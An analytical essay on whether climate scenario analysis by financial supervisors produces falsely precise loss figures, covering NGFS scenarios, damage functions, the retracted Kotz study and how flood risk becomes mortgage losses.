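# The false-precision objection to climate scenario analysis in financial supervision

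## What supervisors ask for and what critics object to

Climate scenario analysis estimates how a financial firm, or a whole financial system, would fare under several assumed futures for the climate and climate policy, none of which is a forecast. Supervisors in many countries now expect banks and insurers to do this analysis, and some supervisors also do it themselves. In December 2026, for example, South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service estimated that extreme weather and carbon-reduction policies could cost 39 financial companies an additional 62.1 trillion won (about $45 billion) over 2026–30. Insurers would bear a large share of that, according to The Korea Times' *Banks, insurers face massive climate-related losses* (2026), though the supervisor added that the companies' reserves cover the whole sum.

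Critics of such exercises say that the numbers are spurious, that producing them becomes a compliance ritual, and that supervisors who demand them stretch their legal powers. The same objections apply, at least at first glance, to recent laws that require developers of the most capable AI systems to assess catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that an AI system causes or enables harm on a mass scale.

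### The supervisor's job and the ORSA

A prudential supervisor is a public authority whose legal task, called its prudential mandate, is to try to keep financial firms safe and sound, so that banks can repay their depositors and insurers can pay their claims. In the United Kingdom, the prudential supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a part of the Bank of England. In *Measure, Model, Tackle, Tailor*, a speech on the Bank's climate work, James Talbot says the primary objective of the committee in charge is the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises and, for insurers, the protection of policyholders. He adds that mandates differ between central banks.

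A supervisor's main tool is requiring firms to hold capital, the owners' money in the firm, which absorbs losses before depositors or policyholders lose anything. General rules set a minimum, but they suit an average firm better than an insurer that mostly covers houses on one stretch of coast. Insurers must therefore also write an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), which sets out their view of their risks and the capital they need to bear them. Banks write a similar assessment of their capital. Climate scenarios fit naturally into these assessments.

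The European Central Bank (ECB) runs climate stress tests and presses banks to assess climate risk, using binding decisions where necessary, according to Debrecen Sun's *ECB to promote climate and nature integration after completion of 2024-2025 plan* (2026). The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, has wanted insurers to include climate scenarios in their own risk and solvency assessments (ORSAs) since 2021. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to conduct climate scenario analysis, as set out in *SS5/25* (2025).

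### How scenario analysis differs from a stress test

An ordinary stress test estimates a firm's losses, usually over one to five years, under a severe but plausible shock, such as a deep recession with a fall in house prices. Supervisors often link the result to capital requirements, so a bank that does badly may have to hold more capital.

Climate scenario analysis usually looks much further ahead. Toronto Centre's *Introduction for Supervisors to Scenarios and Stress Tests of Climate Change Risks* (2023) suggests 2050 as a possible date for testing the effects of a changed climate, because the worst physical effects take decades to arrive. Nobody knows what loans a bank will hold in 2050, and projecting them is complicated, so these exercises generally test today's balance sheet against the future climate. The results can show where a bank is vulnerable now, but not how much it will lose.

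Climate scenarios also differ from stress tests in how their severity is chosen. The designer of a stress test deliberately picks a bad case, and past crises give some idea of how bad a plausible case can be. A set of climate scenarios normally includes both mild and harsh futures, and history is little help in deciding which of them are harsh enough. Toronto Centre warns that even the hottest standard scenario may not count as extreme, since it leaves out tipping points (thresholds beyond which a part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly).

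Most early climate exercises aimed to raise awareness and build skills, and did not set capital requirements. This may change. *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) reports on an updated guide for supervisors that proposes tools for bringing climate risk into prudential supervision. If capital requirements come to depend on the exercises' figures, errors will cost firms money or leave them underprotected, so the false-precision objection will become more serious.

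Authorities use "climate stress test" for both kinds of exercise, so an exercise's horizon, severity and consequences are a safer guide to its kind than its name. The ECB's 2022 test covered a sharp rise in the price of carbon emissions over three years, an ordinary stress-test horizon, and the Korean exercise covered five years.

A scenario exercise does not have to produce a loss figure. A narrative scenario describes a sequence of events and their consequences with few or no modelled numbers. A reverse stress test starts from the firm's failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Both matter to the dispute because firms can use them to think about climate risk without an exact estimate. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS25/25* (2025) lets firms rely more on narratives over long horizons.

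### Physical risk, transition risk and the NGFS scenarios

Climate change can cost a financial firm money in two ways. Physical risk is the risk of loss from the changing climate. It can be acute, as when a flood wrecks houses that secure a bank's mortgages, or chronic, as when rising average temperatures make workers less productive. Transition risk is the risk of loss from changes in policy, technology or markets on the way to a low-carbon economy. For instance, if a government phases out coal power, a coal mine may become worthless and its owner may be unable to repay its loans.

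Toronto Centre points out that a single firm can face both transition risk and physical risk at full strength, rather than trading one off against the other. Its own government may force through very steep emission cuts while other countries do nothing and the warming continues.

The most used reference scenarios come from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of central banks and supervisors founded in December 2017. The NGFS (2025) counted 147 members and 23 observers. It sorts its long-term scenarios into four families, and its *Seven different scenarios to assess transition and physical risks* describes the individual scenarios.

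| Family | Assumed future | Transition risk | Physical risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly | Governments act early and tighten policy gradually | Lower | Lower | Net Zero 2050; Low Demand; Below 2°C |
| Disorderly | Governments act late, or unevenly across countries and sectors | Higher | Lower | Delayed Transition |
| Hot house world | Some governments act, but too weakly to stop significant warming | Lower | Higher | Nationally Determined Contributions; Current Policies |
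| Too little, too late | Governments act late and without coordination, and fail to limit the damage | Higher | Higher | Fragmented World |

Warming reaches about 1.4°C in the Net Zero 2050 scenario and about 3°C in Current Policies. In May 2025 the NGFS added a set of short-term scenarios covering three to five years. OMFIF's *Assessing the immediate climate financial risks in NGFS’ short-term scenarios* (2025) identifies four narratives in the set, including an orderly "Highway to Paris" and a more disruptive "Sudden wake-up call".

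The long-term figures come largely from two kinds of model. An integrated assessment model combines the energy system, the economy and the climate in one set of equations. The NGFS uses three of these for its scenarios. A damage function is an equation that estimates how much economic output is lost from a change in climate.

The NGFS attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, but some users would like a central case. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Developing central climate scenarios* (2026) presents findings from a working group that is trying to help British insurers develop their own "best estimate" scenarios, without prescribing a single answer.

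### False precision

False precision is stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. It is easy to confuse with inaccuracy, which depends on how close the figure is to the truth rather than how finely someone states it.

Take an invented bank with £10 billion of business loans. Banks estimate credit losses from the probability of default (PD), which is the chance that a borrower fails to repay, and the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the loan the bank then loses. Suppose the bank's model finds that some climate scenario raises the PD by 1.37 percentage points, and that the LGD is 40%. The extra expected loss is

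£10,000 million × 0.0137 × 0.40 = £54.8 million.

The arithmetic is correct. But if other models that are at least as good put the rise in PD between 0.5 and 4 percentage points, the evidence only supports a loss between £20 million and £160 million. That range is too wide for the ".8" to be meaningful.

If the scenario occurred and the bank lost £130 million, its estimate of "£54.8 million" would have been precise but inaccurate, while "£20 million to £160 million" would have been vague but accurate. If the bank lost £55 million instead, its estimate would have been accurate but still falsely precise, because the evidence didn't favour that figure over the rest of the range when the bank published it. Rounding to "about £50 million" doesn't help much, since the reader still can't tell that a loss of £160 million was plausible.

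Supervisors differ widely in how they present scenario results. The Korean total has three significant figures, and The Korea Times gives no range around it. In its annual climate disclosure, the Bank of England (2026) describes a severe but plausible scenario in which investors rapidly reprice assets to reflect climate risk. It describes the result in words, saying the move in prices could be comparable to those in recent episodes of market stress. That wording is harder to fault, but a board can't easily use it to set a lending limit.

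Giving a range avoids false precision only if someone can justify both ends of it. This is possible for measurable risks. A motor insurer with a million policies and decades of claims, for example, can estimate how many accidents to expect next year and how far the actual number might differ. Much of the long-run climate problem involves deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model or on the probabilities of outcomes. Toronto Centre traces this uncertainty to the future path of emissions (which depends on politics, technology, growth and consumer tastes), to the effect of warming on weather and sea level, and to tipping points and chain reactions. The usual statistical tools, including probability of default (PD) and loss given default (LGD), assume that the future will resemble the past, which is probably untrue of climate risk.

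In November 2024 the NGFS (2024) replaced its damage function, which showed how much the choice of model matters. The estimated loss of world output in 2050 under Current Policies rose from 5% to 15%, mostly because of the new function. A margin of one or two percentage points around the old figure would have been far too narrow to include the new one. In December 2025 *Nature* retracted the paper behind the new function, and the NGFS told its users the same day.

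But deep uncertainty does not apply to every climate risk. Estimating a mortgage lender's flood losses for next winter is much more like the motor insurer's problem than like predicting the state of the world economy in 2050.

### Three objections that stand or fall separately

The false-precision objection is that climate loss figures are more exact than deep uncertainty allows. Public Citizen's *2024 Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Climate Scenario Analysis Comment* (2024) warns that regulators "may mistake granularity for accuracy". The American campaign group wrote it with two others for the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. The NGFS itself urges care with its most granular results.

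Supervisors tend to reply that scenarios are not predictions. At a Manila conference in October 2026, Frank Elderson of the ECB said that nobody can predict the future with certainty, but supervisors can still try to understand how risks may evolve and find vulnerabilities, according to SunStar's *BSP brings global leaders to Manila to advance climate resilience*. This answers about half of the objection, because nobody has to say how likely a hypothetical scenario is. But someone still has to estimate the loss in pounds or won that the scenario would cause, and that estimate can be wrong even if the scenario is hypothetical. In the example of the invented bank, the models' loss estimates differed eightfold even though the scenario was the same.

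The compliance objection is that a firm can buy a model, fill in the templates, send the report to its supervisor and go on lending exactly as before. Supervisors worry about this as well. When the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed its new expectations, it stressed that firms need to "move beyond compliance" and show how the results inform their decisions.

The mandate objection is about legal authority. Parliaments gave supervisors the task of keeping firms sound, and critics suspect that climate exercises are a way of making climate policy without a vote. One critic, the economist John Cochrane, argues that climate change poses no danger to the financial system on any horizon a regulator can assess. Central bankers deny that they are making climate policy. Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, told the Manila conference that the challenge is to fulfil existing mandates in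 changed conditions, according to SunStar, and Talbot says that climate policy is for governments to decide. But the NGFS has given the critics some support. In its guidance to users, it calls early action towards net zero by 2050 the optimal path for minimising climate-related risks and losses, which is partly a finding about financial risk and partly advice to governments.

These objections are often raised together, but none of them implies another. Suppose a supervisor asks a bank for its flood losses on mortgages in 2050, to the nearest £100,000. Such losses fall squarely within a prudential mandate, but the figure is spurious. Or suppose an insurer produces a well-founded estimate of next year's storm claims, and its board files the report and changes nothing. The request was lawful, but the exercise was still a ritual. A supervisor might also use reliable emissions data to make banks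 stop lending to a coal company whose failure would threaten none of them. The banks act on the data, but the supervisor has probably exceeded its mandate.

These objections have different remedies. Better models or wider ranges won't make a board read the report, and a new statute won't improve a damage function. The objections can still be connected in practice. Managers who think a number is spurious have a good reason to ignore it, and a supervisor who can't show that a risk is material will have a harder time claiming that the law covers it. But critics have to argue for these links in each case, because showing that a figure is unreliable doesn't by itself show that the supervisor should not have asked for it.

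### Inflated risk or hidden risk

The critics of the numbers also disagree among themselves about which way the numbers are wrong.

Some say that the figures invent or inflate a risk. Cochrane is in this camp. So is the policy scholar Roger Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, who writes that governments and international organisations built implausible high-emission scenarios into policy and regulation. His occasion was a decision by the committee that designs emission scenarios for climate modellers. It had dropped its most extreme cases, and it now describes the old high-end emission levels as implausible. (Pielke himself says "impossible", which is stronger.)

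This is a real problem for any bank or supervisor that used those scenarios, but less of a problem for those that used the NGFS set. Toronto Centre puts warming under RCP8.5, the best known of the discarded scenarios, at about 4.3°C, while the NGFS's Current Policies scenario reaches about 3°C around 2100. An exercise built on Current Policies could still exaggerate losses, but RCP8.5 would not be the cause.

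Others say the figures understate the risk. Public Citizen thinks scenario analysis "grossly underestimates" the danger and gives banks and regulators a false sense of security. Carbon Tracker objects in *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* that even the higher loss estimates of 2024 assume strong economic growth despite high warming. Some actuaries also think the figures are too low. Sandy Trust, whose comments to the *Guardian* appear in Macao News' *The economic cost of climate change may be far higher*, lists tipping points, migration, conflict and damage to health among the things the NGFS leaves out.

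Critics can sincerely object to false precision and still want opposite things from supervisors. Those who think climate risk is inflated want supervisors to demand less. Public Citizen wants supervisors to act without waiting for better models and to make banks show why their current business should continue.

The charge of false precision can't settle this disagreement, because a falsely precise estimate can be either too high or too low. The invented bank's estimate was £54.8 million, but the true figure could have been £20 million or £160 million. A critic who argues that it is near one end of that range needs separate evidence about emissions, damage or what the model omits.

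## From emissions to lost output: pathways and damage functions

A loss figure for 2050 starts with an assumption about how much carbon dioxide the world will emit. A climate model turns those emissions into warming, and a damage function turns the warming into lost output. A bank or insurer then works out what its own borrowers or policyholders might lose. An error early in this chain carries through to the end, and in November 2024 a large one entered the NGFS scenarios.

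### From emissions to warming

An emissions pathway is a year-by-year assumption about how much the world will emit. In 2025 the world released a record 38.1 billion tonnes of CO₂ from fossil fuels and cement, according to Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*. To extend the pathway to 2100, modellers make assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy. An integrated assessment model then calculates how much coal, oil and gas the world would burn under those assumptions.

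Oceans and plants absorb part of the CO₂, and the rest stays in the air and traps heat. Climate scientists express this extra heating in watts per square metre. The RCP8.5 pathway is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre it reaches in 2100. A climate model estimates how much temperatures rise in response.

The same emissions can lead to different amounts of warming, because nobody knows exactly how much carbon the oceans and forests will absorb, or how strongly the climate will react to what remains in the air. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, set out the newest official pathways for climate modellers. They want most models to start from emissions rather than from a fixed concentration of CO₂, so that the results include more of this uncertainty. A figure such as "3°C" for a pathway in a scenario table is usually only the middle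 of a range.

### The dispute over the highest pathways

Hausfather (2026) explains in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that climate modelling groups run a coordinated set of simulations of the future every few years. RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5 were the highest-emissions pathways in earlier rounds. The committee behind the new set dropped them as implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions.

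Pielke welcomes the decision but rejects the first two reasons. In his view, the old pathways were flawed because they assumed a rapid global shift to coal that was not happening. If the committee is right, a bank that tested itself against RCP8.5 ten years ago made a reasonable choice that has since become outdated, whereas Pielke's view implies that the choice was poor even then.

Part of the dispute is over whether RCP8.5 should be called "business as usual", meaning a world that burns fossil fuels without any climate policy. Many researchers used that label, and Pielke quotes two senior American scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, who still defended it as accurate in 2021. A pathway can be useful for studying the effects of extreme warming even if it is a bad guess about business as usual. Van Vuuren and colleagues keep a high pathway in the new set for this purpose, alongside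 medium ones based on current policy and low ones in line with international agreements.

The new top pathway, HIGH, is meant to be "as high as plausible". Pielke (2026) says in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* that the committee published no formal analysis of whether it is. He did his own analysis, using the amount of carbon the world emits per unit of energy it uses. That ratio has fallen by about 0.4% a year since 1900, and at the same rate it would reach 0.370 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year in 2100. In HIGH, it falls at the historical rate until 2050 and then stops falling, ending the century at 0.471, about a quarter above the trend. Pielke finds this implausible unless someone can justify it. He accepts HIGH's coal use, which reaches one and a half times the 2025 level, as extreme but possible.

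Pielke's own estimate of warming is lower. In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, he starts with the 1,318 pathways that have complete fossil-fuel emissions data in the database of the last assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). He keeps those whose emissions growth between 2005 and 2050 stays close to the observed record and to the International Energy Agency's projections. Their median warming in 2100 is 2.1°C. If he uses the agency's projection for current policies, in which emissions stay near today's level, the figure rises to 2.7°C.

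The filter is sensible, but it partly determines the answer. It excludes any future in which governments abandon their policies and emissions growth moves well away from the agency's projection. And since the 2.1°C is a median, it doesn't reflect the chance that the climate reacts more strongly than expected. A supervisor who wants a severe case therefore has reasons to look higher. The NGFS's Current Policies scenario, at about 3°C, is a little above Pielke's 2.7°C, which is acceptable for an exercise meant to include harsh futures. The larger problems with the NGFS's loss figures arise in the next step, when warming is converted into lost output.

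### How a damage function works

A common form of damage function is the quadratic:

D(T) = a × T²

Here T is warming in °C above the pre-industrial level, a is a constant that economists estimate, and D is the share of output lost. World output is then Y × (1 − D), where Y is what the world would have produced without climate change.

Suppose the loss at 3°C is 2%. Then a is 0.02 ÷ 9, and the loss at 6°C is (0.02 ÷ 9) × 36, or 8%, which is four times the loss for twice the warming.

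Nothing in nature requires the square, and other shapes fit the evidence about as well. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a function from a meta-analysis of 69 earlier estimates, and this one mixes a straight line with a quadratic:

D(T) = 0.01 × (0.45 × T + 0.082 × T²)

For comparison, the same paper cites DICE, probably the best-known integrated assessment model, in which the loss is 3.12% at 3°C. Losses in DICE are proportional to the square of warming, so this figure determines the losses at other temperatures.

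| Damage function | Loss at 2.1°C (Pielke's median) | Loss at 3°C (Current Policies) | Loss at 4.3°C (RCP8.5) | Loss at 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| Meta-analysis | 1.3% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| DICE | 1.5% | 3.1% | 6.4% | 12.5% |

The worked example and the meta-analysis function give almost identical losses at 3°C but very different ones at 6°C. No data can show which is right at 6°C, because no modern economy has experienced that much warming. The loss also depends on the choice of pathway. In the worked example, replacing RCP8.5 with Pielke's median cuts it from about 4% to 1%.

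All of these losses are small next to economic growth. A world economy that grows by 2% a year is 4.4 times as large after 75 years, and a 2% loss of output at that point equals about one year's growth. Producing loss estimates of 20% or 60% requires a different kind of damage function.

### Level effects and growth effects

The functions in the table describe a level effect, in which warming lowers output for as long as the warming lasts but does not change the underlying growth rate. In a growth effect, warming slows growth, so the losses accumulate over time.

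Suppose a heatwave ruins crops and closes building sites, leaving a country's output 1% below its trend at the end of the year. With a level effect, output returns to the trend once temperatures are normal again. With a growth effect, the country never catches up, perhaps because firms cancelled investments. It starts the next year 1% below its old trend, and another heatwave takes a further 1% from that lower base.

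Very small but persistent reductions in growth add up to large losses in output. If growth is 1.9% a year instead of 2%, after 75 years the economy is 4.10 times its original size instead of 4.42 times, so output is about 7% lower. That loss is nearly as large as the loss from 6°C of warming in the quadratic example, yet the difference in annual growth, a tenth of a percentage point, is smaller than many routine revisions to national growth figures.

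The meta-analysis behind the second row of the table also includes a growth version, in which 3°C of warming lowers annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points. If that reduction built up evenly from zero over 75 years, output would end up about 20% lower. In the level version, the loss of output at the same temperature is 2.1%. Economists who agree about the pathway, the warming and most of the underlying studies can therefore disagree tenfold about the loss, purely because they disagree about whether economies recover.

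To tell whether heat reduces the level of output or its growth rate, economists can look at growth in the years after a hot year. A rebound points to a level effect, and no rebound points to a growth effect. But the further they look ahead, the harder it is to separate the effect of heat from the effects of recessions, wars and changes of government, and most countries have only a few decades of good data.

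### The Kotz paper and its adoption by the NGFS

In April 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change*, whose answer lay between the two extremes. The paper used data from more than 1,600 regions in 83 countries over four decades. This provided many more observations than earlier studies had, since they mostly used one growth figure per country and year.

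They estimated how each region's growth responded to changes in its climate, including daily variability and extremes as well as yearly averages. Their model allowed a degree of warming to do more harm in a hot region than in a cool one. They also estimated from the data how long the harm lasted, up to about ten years, whereas earlier work had assumed that it either ended at once or continued indefinitely. They then applied the estimated responses to climate projections.

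The study projected that the world would lose 19% of its income by 2050, compared with a world without climate change, almost regardless of emissions in the meantime. With high emissions, the loss would reach about 62% by 2100. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, a syndicated Washington Post story, these losses were three times as large as earlier estimates. The 2100 figure used RCP8.5, as Pielke points out in *Too Big to Fail*, so the dispute about pathways affects it directly.

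Most of the estimated loss came from the lags. Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found that in the paper's model a change in temperature hurt growth as much seven years later as in the year it happened. If a degree of warming takes one percentage point off growth in a single year, output ends up 1% lower, but if it does so in that year and each of the next seven, output ends up nearly 8% lower. Hopper thought such a lasting effect was economically odd enough to need very strong statistical support, and he found little. One of *Nature*'s reviewers had admitted to "a hard time in believing the results", but later approved the paper.

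The NGFS adopted the paper's damage function in Phase V of its long-term scenarios, published on 5 November 2024. Its reasons included the wider set of climate variables and the partly persistent losses, which it saw as a middle way between purely temporary and permanent ones. It warned users that the function left out sea-level rise, tipping points and future adaptation. But at the launch it also claimed that its scenarios "now more accurately reflect current reality", which is a strong claim to base on one seven-month-old paper. The new function tripled the projected loss under Current Policies in 2050, and the loss in 2100 came to 30% of world output, according to Carbon Tracker.

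According to Pielke, the US Congressional Budget Office, the OECD, the World Bank and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility also used the paper.

### Uzbekistan's data

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, then at Stanford University, re-estimated the model repeatedly, leaving out one country each time. Removing any country other than Uzbekistan barely changed the projections, but without Uzbekistan the projected loss for 2050 fell from 19% to 6% and the loss for 2100 from 62% to 23%.

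In the paper's data, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90% in 2000, and in 2010 it rose by more than 90% in some regions. The World Bank's figures for the country over the past 40 years range from a fall of 0.2% to growth of 7.7%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the source figures for 1995–99, which someone had converted into local currency at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price levels. As a result, the series jumped where later data from the national statistical agency began.

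A country with so small an economy could distort a global result because a standard regression squares each error, so a 90% collapse in output counts 900 times as much as a 3% dip. If the false collapse coincides with a year of unusual temperature or rain, the model attributes the collapse to the weather.

Economists had some warning of this. Pretis, Schwarz, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures*, checked the data behind a similar regression for outliers and found 81, when they would have expected about seven by chance. They suspected that measurement errors or the collapse of the Soviet Union had caused them. They also found little evidence that variability within the year, one of the Kotz paper's new features, affects growth once a model includes average temperature.

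### Regions that move together

The second critique came from Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK, where the people he criticised also work. In *Matters Arising*, Schötz (2025) accepts the data for the sake of argument and asks how much information they contain.

The paper divides each country into about 20 regions on average. If the regions were independent, they would provide 20 times as much evidence as one national figure, but if they all boom and slump together, the extra regions add almost nothing. Schötz measured the correlations in the part of growth that the model leaves unexplained. The average correlation was 0.65 between regions of the same country, where 1 would mean that they move in perfect step, and close to zero between one year and the next in the same region. The paper allowed for correlation over time, where there was hardly any,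 and ignored correlation between regions.

Under the standard formula, an average of n equally correlated observations carries as much information as an average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between each pair. With a correlation of 0.65, 20 regions are therefore equivalent to about one and a half independent regions. This is only a rough guide because the regression is more complicated than an average, but it explains how a dataset of 1,600 regions can contain much less information than 1,600 independent observations would.

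When Schötz reran the analysis with this correlation included, average temperature, the paper's most important variable, no longer had a statistically significant effect. The original paper found that losses under high and low emissions would become distinguishable in 2049, but in his version this doesn't happen before 2100. The climate variables explained little of the variation in growth to begin with. The model accounted for 25.5% of it without them and 29.1% with all of them and their lags.

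This doesn't mean that climate damage is zero, because an effect can be real and large even when the data are too noisy to show it. Schötz claims that this dataset and method can't provide the robust evidence that policy needs.

### Revision and retraction

The authors posted a revised analysis in August 2025, on the day the first critique appeared. They corrected the Uzbek figures and removed growth rates calculated across two data sources. They added another control for economic trends unrelated to climate, and widened the uncertainty to allow for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. On 3 December 2025 they retracted the paper, because they and *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction.

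*Retraction Note* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2025) reports that the range of mid-century losses widened from 11–29% to 6–31% in the revised version. The probability that damages under different emissions would diverge by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%. The note gives no central estimate, but PIK reports that it fell from 18.8% to 17.4%. The revised version had not passed peer review at the time of the retraction.

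The researchers take this to mean that their main conclusions stand. PIK (2025) told the news site Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms but still found substantial damage to productivity, greater than the cost of ambitious climate policy. The critics disagree. Hsiang, quoted in the Daily Herald, objected to "changing the setup of an experiment to get the answer you want". PIK replies that every change addressed a point the critics had raised.

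It is hard to tell from the published figures who is right, because PIK gives a single result for the corrected data and the new controls together. That result doesn't show what the original model would have produced with only the Uzbek data corrected. PIK adds that the estimate now stays within the main range when Uzbekistan is left out. This is somewhat reassuring, but the range starts at 6%, so it already includes the figure that critics got by dropping Uzbekistan from the original model.

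Schötz also criticised the revision, telling Retraction Watch (2025) that it still ignores strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The authors replied that the correlations fade with distance, but Schötz's table supports his objection. Regions of the same country that are more than 1,000 km apart have a correlation of 0.66, practically the same as those closer together, while regions less than 1,000 km apart but in different countries have a correlation of only 0.17. National borders seem to matter far more than distance. If so, a 500 km limit wrongly treats distant parts of Russia or the United States as independent, and even the 6–31% range is probably too narrow.

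### The NGFS's reply and its critics

The NGFS first responded in August 2025, when the critiques appeared, telling users that the analysis had been revised "with limited impacts on results". That was fair for the central estimate but not for the range, whose lower end had almost halved. The notice also relied on a revision that had not yet been peer reviewed.

On the day of the retraction, the NGFS put out a longer statement. It said that its scenarios illustrate plausible pathways and are not forecasts, and it asked users to be aware of the retraction when interpreting Phase V results.

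This defends the pathways but not the damage function, for which the NGFS had just lost the published evidence.

The NGFS made a stronger case when it explained how much of its work did not depend on the paper. A cover note from the NGFS (2025) lists the affected outputs: the runs of one integrated assessment model, REMIND-MAgPIE, that include physical damage; all results for physical or combined risk from NiGEM, a model of the world economy; and the figures for lost GDP taken directly from the damage function. Results for transition risk alone remain valid, except in those REMIND-MAgPIE runs, as do the short-term scenarios and the estimates for acute physical risk. Banks could therefore still use Phase V to estimate how a carbon price would affect their borrowers, but could no longer rely on its NiGEM results for long-run physical losses.

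The NGFS also announced a new independent scientific advisory committee and promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. There was no news of those scenarios by September 2026.

Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, considered this far too little and argued that the only proper response was to ignore the Phase V results altogether. Hopper had already asked why the NGFS didn't withdraw the model when it learned of the data error. He pointed out that anyone could have confirmed the problem in about a day by rerunning the published code without Uzbekistan's data.

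Some of Pielke's criticism goes too far. Ignoring all of Phase V would mean discarding transition results that never used the damage function. He also dates the NGFS's publication to 8 November 2024, two days after *Nature* attached a public warning to the paper, but the NGFS's overview of Phase V and Carbon Tracker both point to 5 November, the day before the warning. His only evidence for hinting that *Nature* held back the critiques until a new version of the paper was ready is the coincidence of dates.

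But the main criticism is still valid. The NGFS gave a new paper great weight in bank supervision, and either did not run an easy test that would have exposed the error or did not act on the result. It took nine months after *Nature*'s warning to notify its users. Even after the retraction, it left them to decide what to do with the affected figures, when it could have withdrawn those figures and kept the rest.

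The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, defends the wider field in *Climate economics isn't broken*. It replies that a dispute about the exact damage does not remove the threat. It has made its own projections from other data, without the Uzbek error, and says they agree with the Kotz estimates in sign and order of magnitude.

This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from the retraction that climate change is harmless, but it is a weak defence of the NGFS figures. Losses of 6% and 19% have the same sign and roughly the same order of magnitude, yet a bank that planned for one would be badly prepared for the other. Hsiang co-wrote a 2015 study that found large damages from warming, which EDHEC cites in support of its case, but he still thought the Kotz numbers were wrong.

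### One bad dataset or a bad method

The error in Uzbekistan's data was large enough to triple the result, and it has now been corrected. But a sound estimate should not move from 19% to 6% because of one small economy, and the correction brought the figure back up to 17% only together with other changes to the model. The result depends heavily on the choice of controls, and better Uzbek data won't fix that.

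The view that the authors understated their uncertainty has more support. They have conceded this, and Schötz's correlations suggest that they should concede more. As a rough illustration, if the NGFS's estimate of a 15% loss in 2050 had the same proportional uncertainty as the revised estimate, it would range from about 5% to 25%. The low end is about the same as the old NGFS figure of 5%, which Phase V replaced as out of date. On this evidence, the NGFS could not be very confident that its estimate needed to change at all, let alone triple.

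It is harder to say whether the whole approach is flawed. Hopper thinks nobody can yet derive a usable damage function from past growth and weather, and he cites a test of 800 plausible versions whose results ran from large gains to large losses. On the other side, a scientific review reported in Down To Earth finds that the damage from each tonne of carbon could be up to four times higher than economists had estimated. Some newer studies also drop the assumption that a country's growth depends only on its own weather. Neal (2025) argues that trade and supply chains expose every economy to weather elsewhere, and tests how including that weather changes three existing models. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig go further and use global temperature instead of local temperature, as Owen and Schneider describe in *Global or Local?*

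Each alternative has its own weakness. EDHEC Climate Institute's *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages* objects that Bilal and Känzig's single link between world temperature and GDP doesn't show which places and industries suffer the loss, or through which channels. A bank needs those details to adjust its lending.

Past data make it likely that warming reduces output, but they don't determine the size of the loss to within a factor of three, and probably not to within a factor of five. This seriously limits the reliability of any single figure for 2050 and is a reason to distrust capital rules that depend on one. The NGFS could have published Phase V with several damage functions, so that users saw how far the losses diverged. If its next scenarios again use only one function, basing it on a better paper will make the loss figure more respectable but not much more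 certain.

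## From local hazards to loan losses: how far firms' estimates diverge

Damage functions cover whole economies, but a mortgage lender needs to know whether a river will flood the houses it has lent against. It uses a separate series of models to estimate how changes in the global climate will affect individual addresses, and then how damage to buildings could lead to unpaid loans. Banks and their suppliers make modelling choices at every step, and their estimates for the same property or borrower often differ widely.

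### How a flood becomes a credit loss

The chain starts with a global climate model, which divides the Earth into grid cells. *A Risk Professional's Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025), a study by the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), puts the typical width of a cell at 100 to 250 km. One cell can contain a whole city and the hills behind it, yet the model gives a single rainfall figure for all of it. Modellers therefore downscale the results into estimates for smaller areas, either by running a finer regional model or by using statistical links between large-scale weather and local records.

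The next link is usually a catastrophe model. Recorded history contains too few extreme floods and hurricanes, so the model simulates a very large number of realistic ones and estimates the damage each would do to buildings in its path. Modellers express severity as a return period: a 200-year flood has a 1-in-200 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. A vulnerability curve converts water depth into a damage ratio, the share of a building's value destroyed. To represent a future climate, modellers change how often the simulated events occur or scale up the losses.

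The bank lowers the value of the house by the damage that insurance wouldn't cover. This raises the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the loan as a percentage of the property's value. The bank's ordinary credit model converts the higher LTV into a new PD and LGD.

Suppose a house is worth £250,000, including £100,000 for the land, and has a £200,000 mortgage. If the borrower defaults, the bank can sell the house for 85% of its value. These figures and the probabilities of default (PDs) below are invented.

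| Damage to the building | Insurance | Value after the flood | LTV | PD | LGD | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | £250,000 | 80% | 1% | 0% | £0 |
| 15% | None | £227,500 | 88% | 1.5% | 3% | about £100 |
| 30% | None | £205,000 | 98% | 3% | 13% | about £770 |
| 60% | None | £160,000 | 125% | 8% | 32% | about £5,100 |

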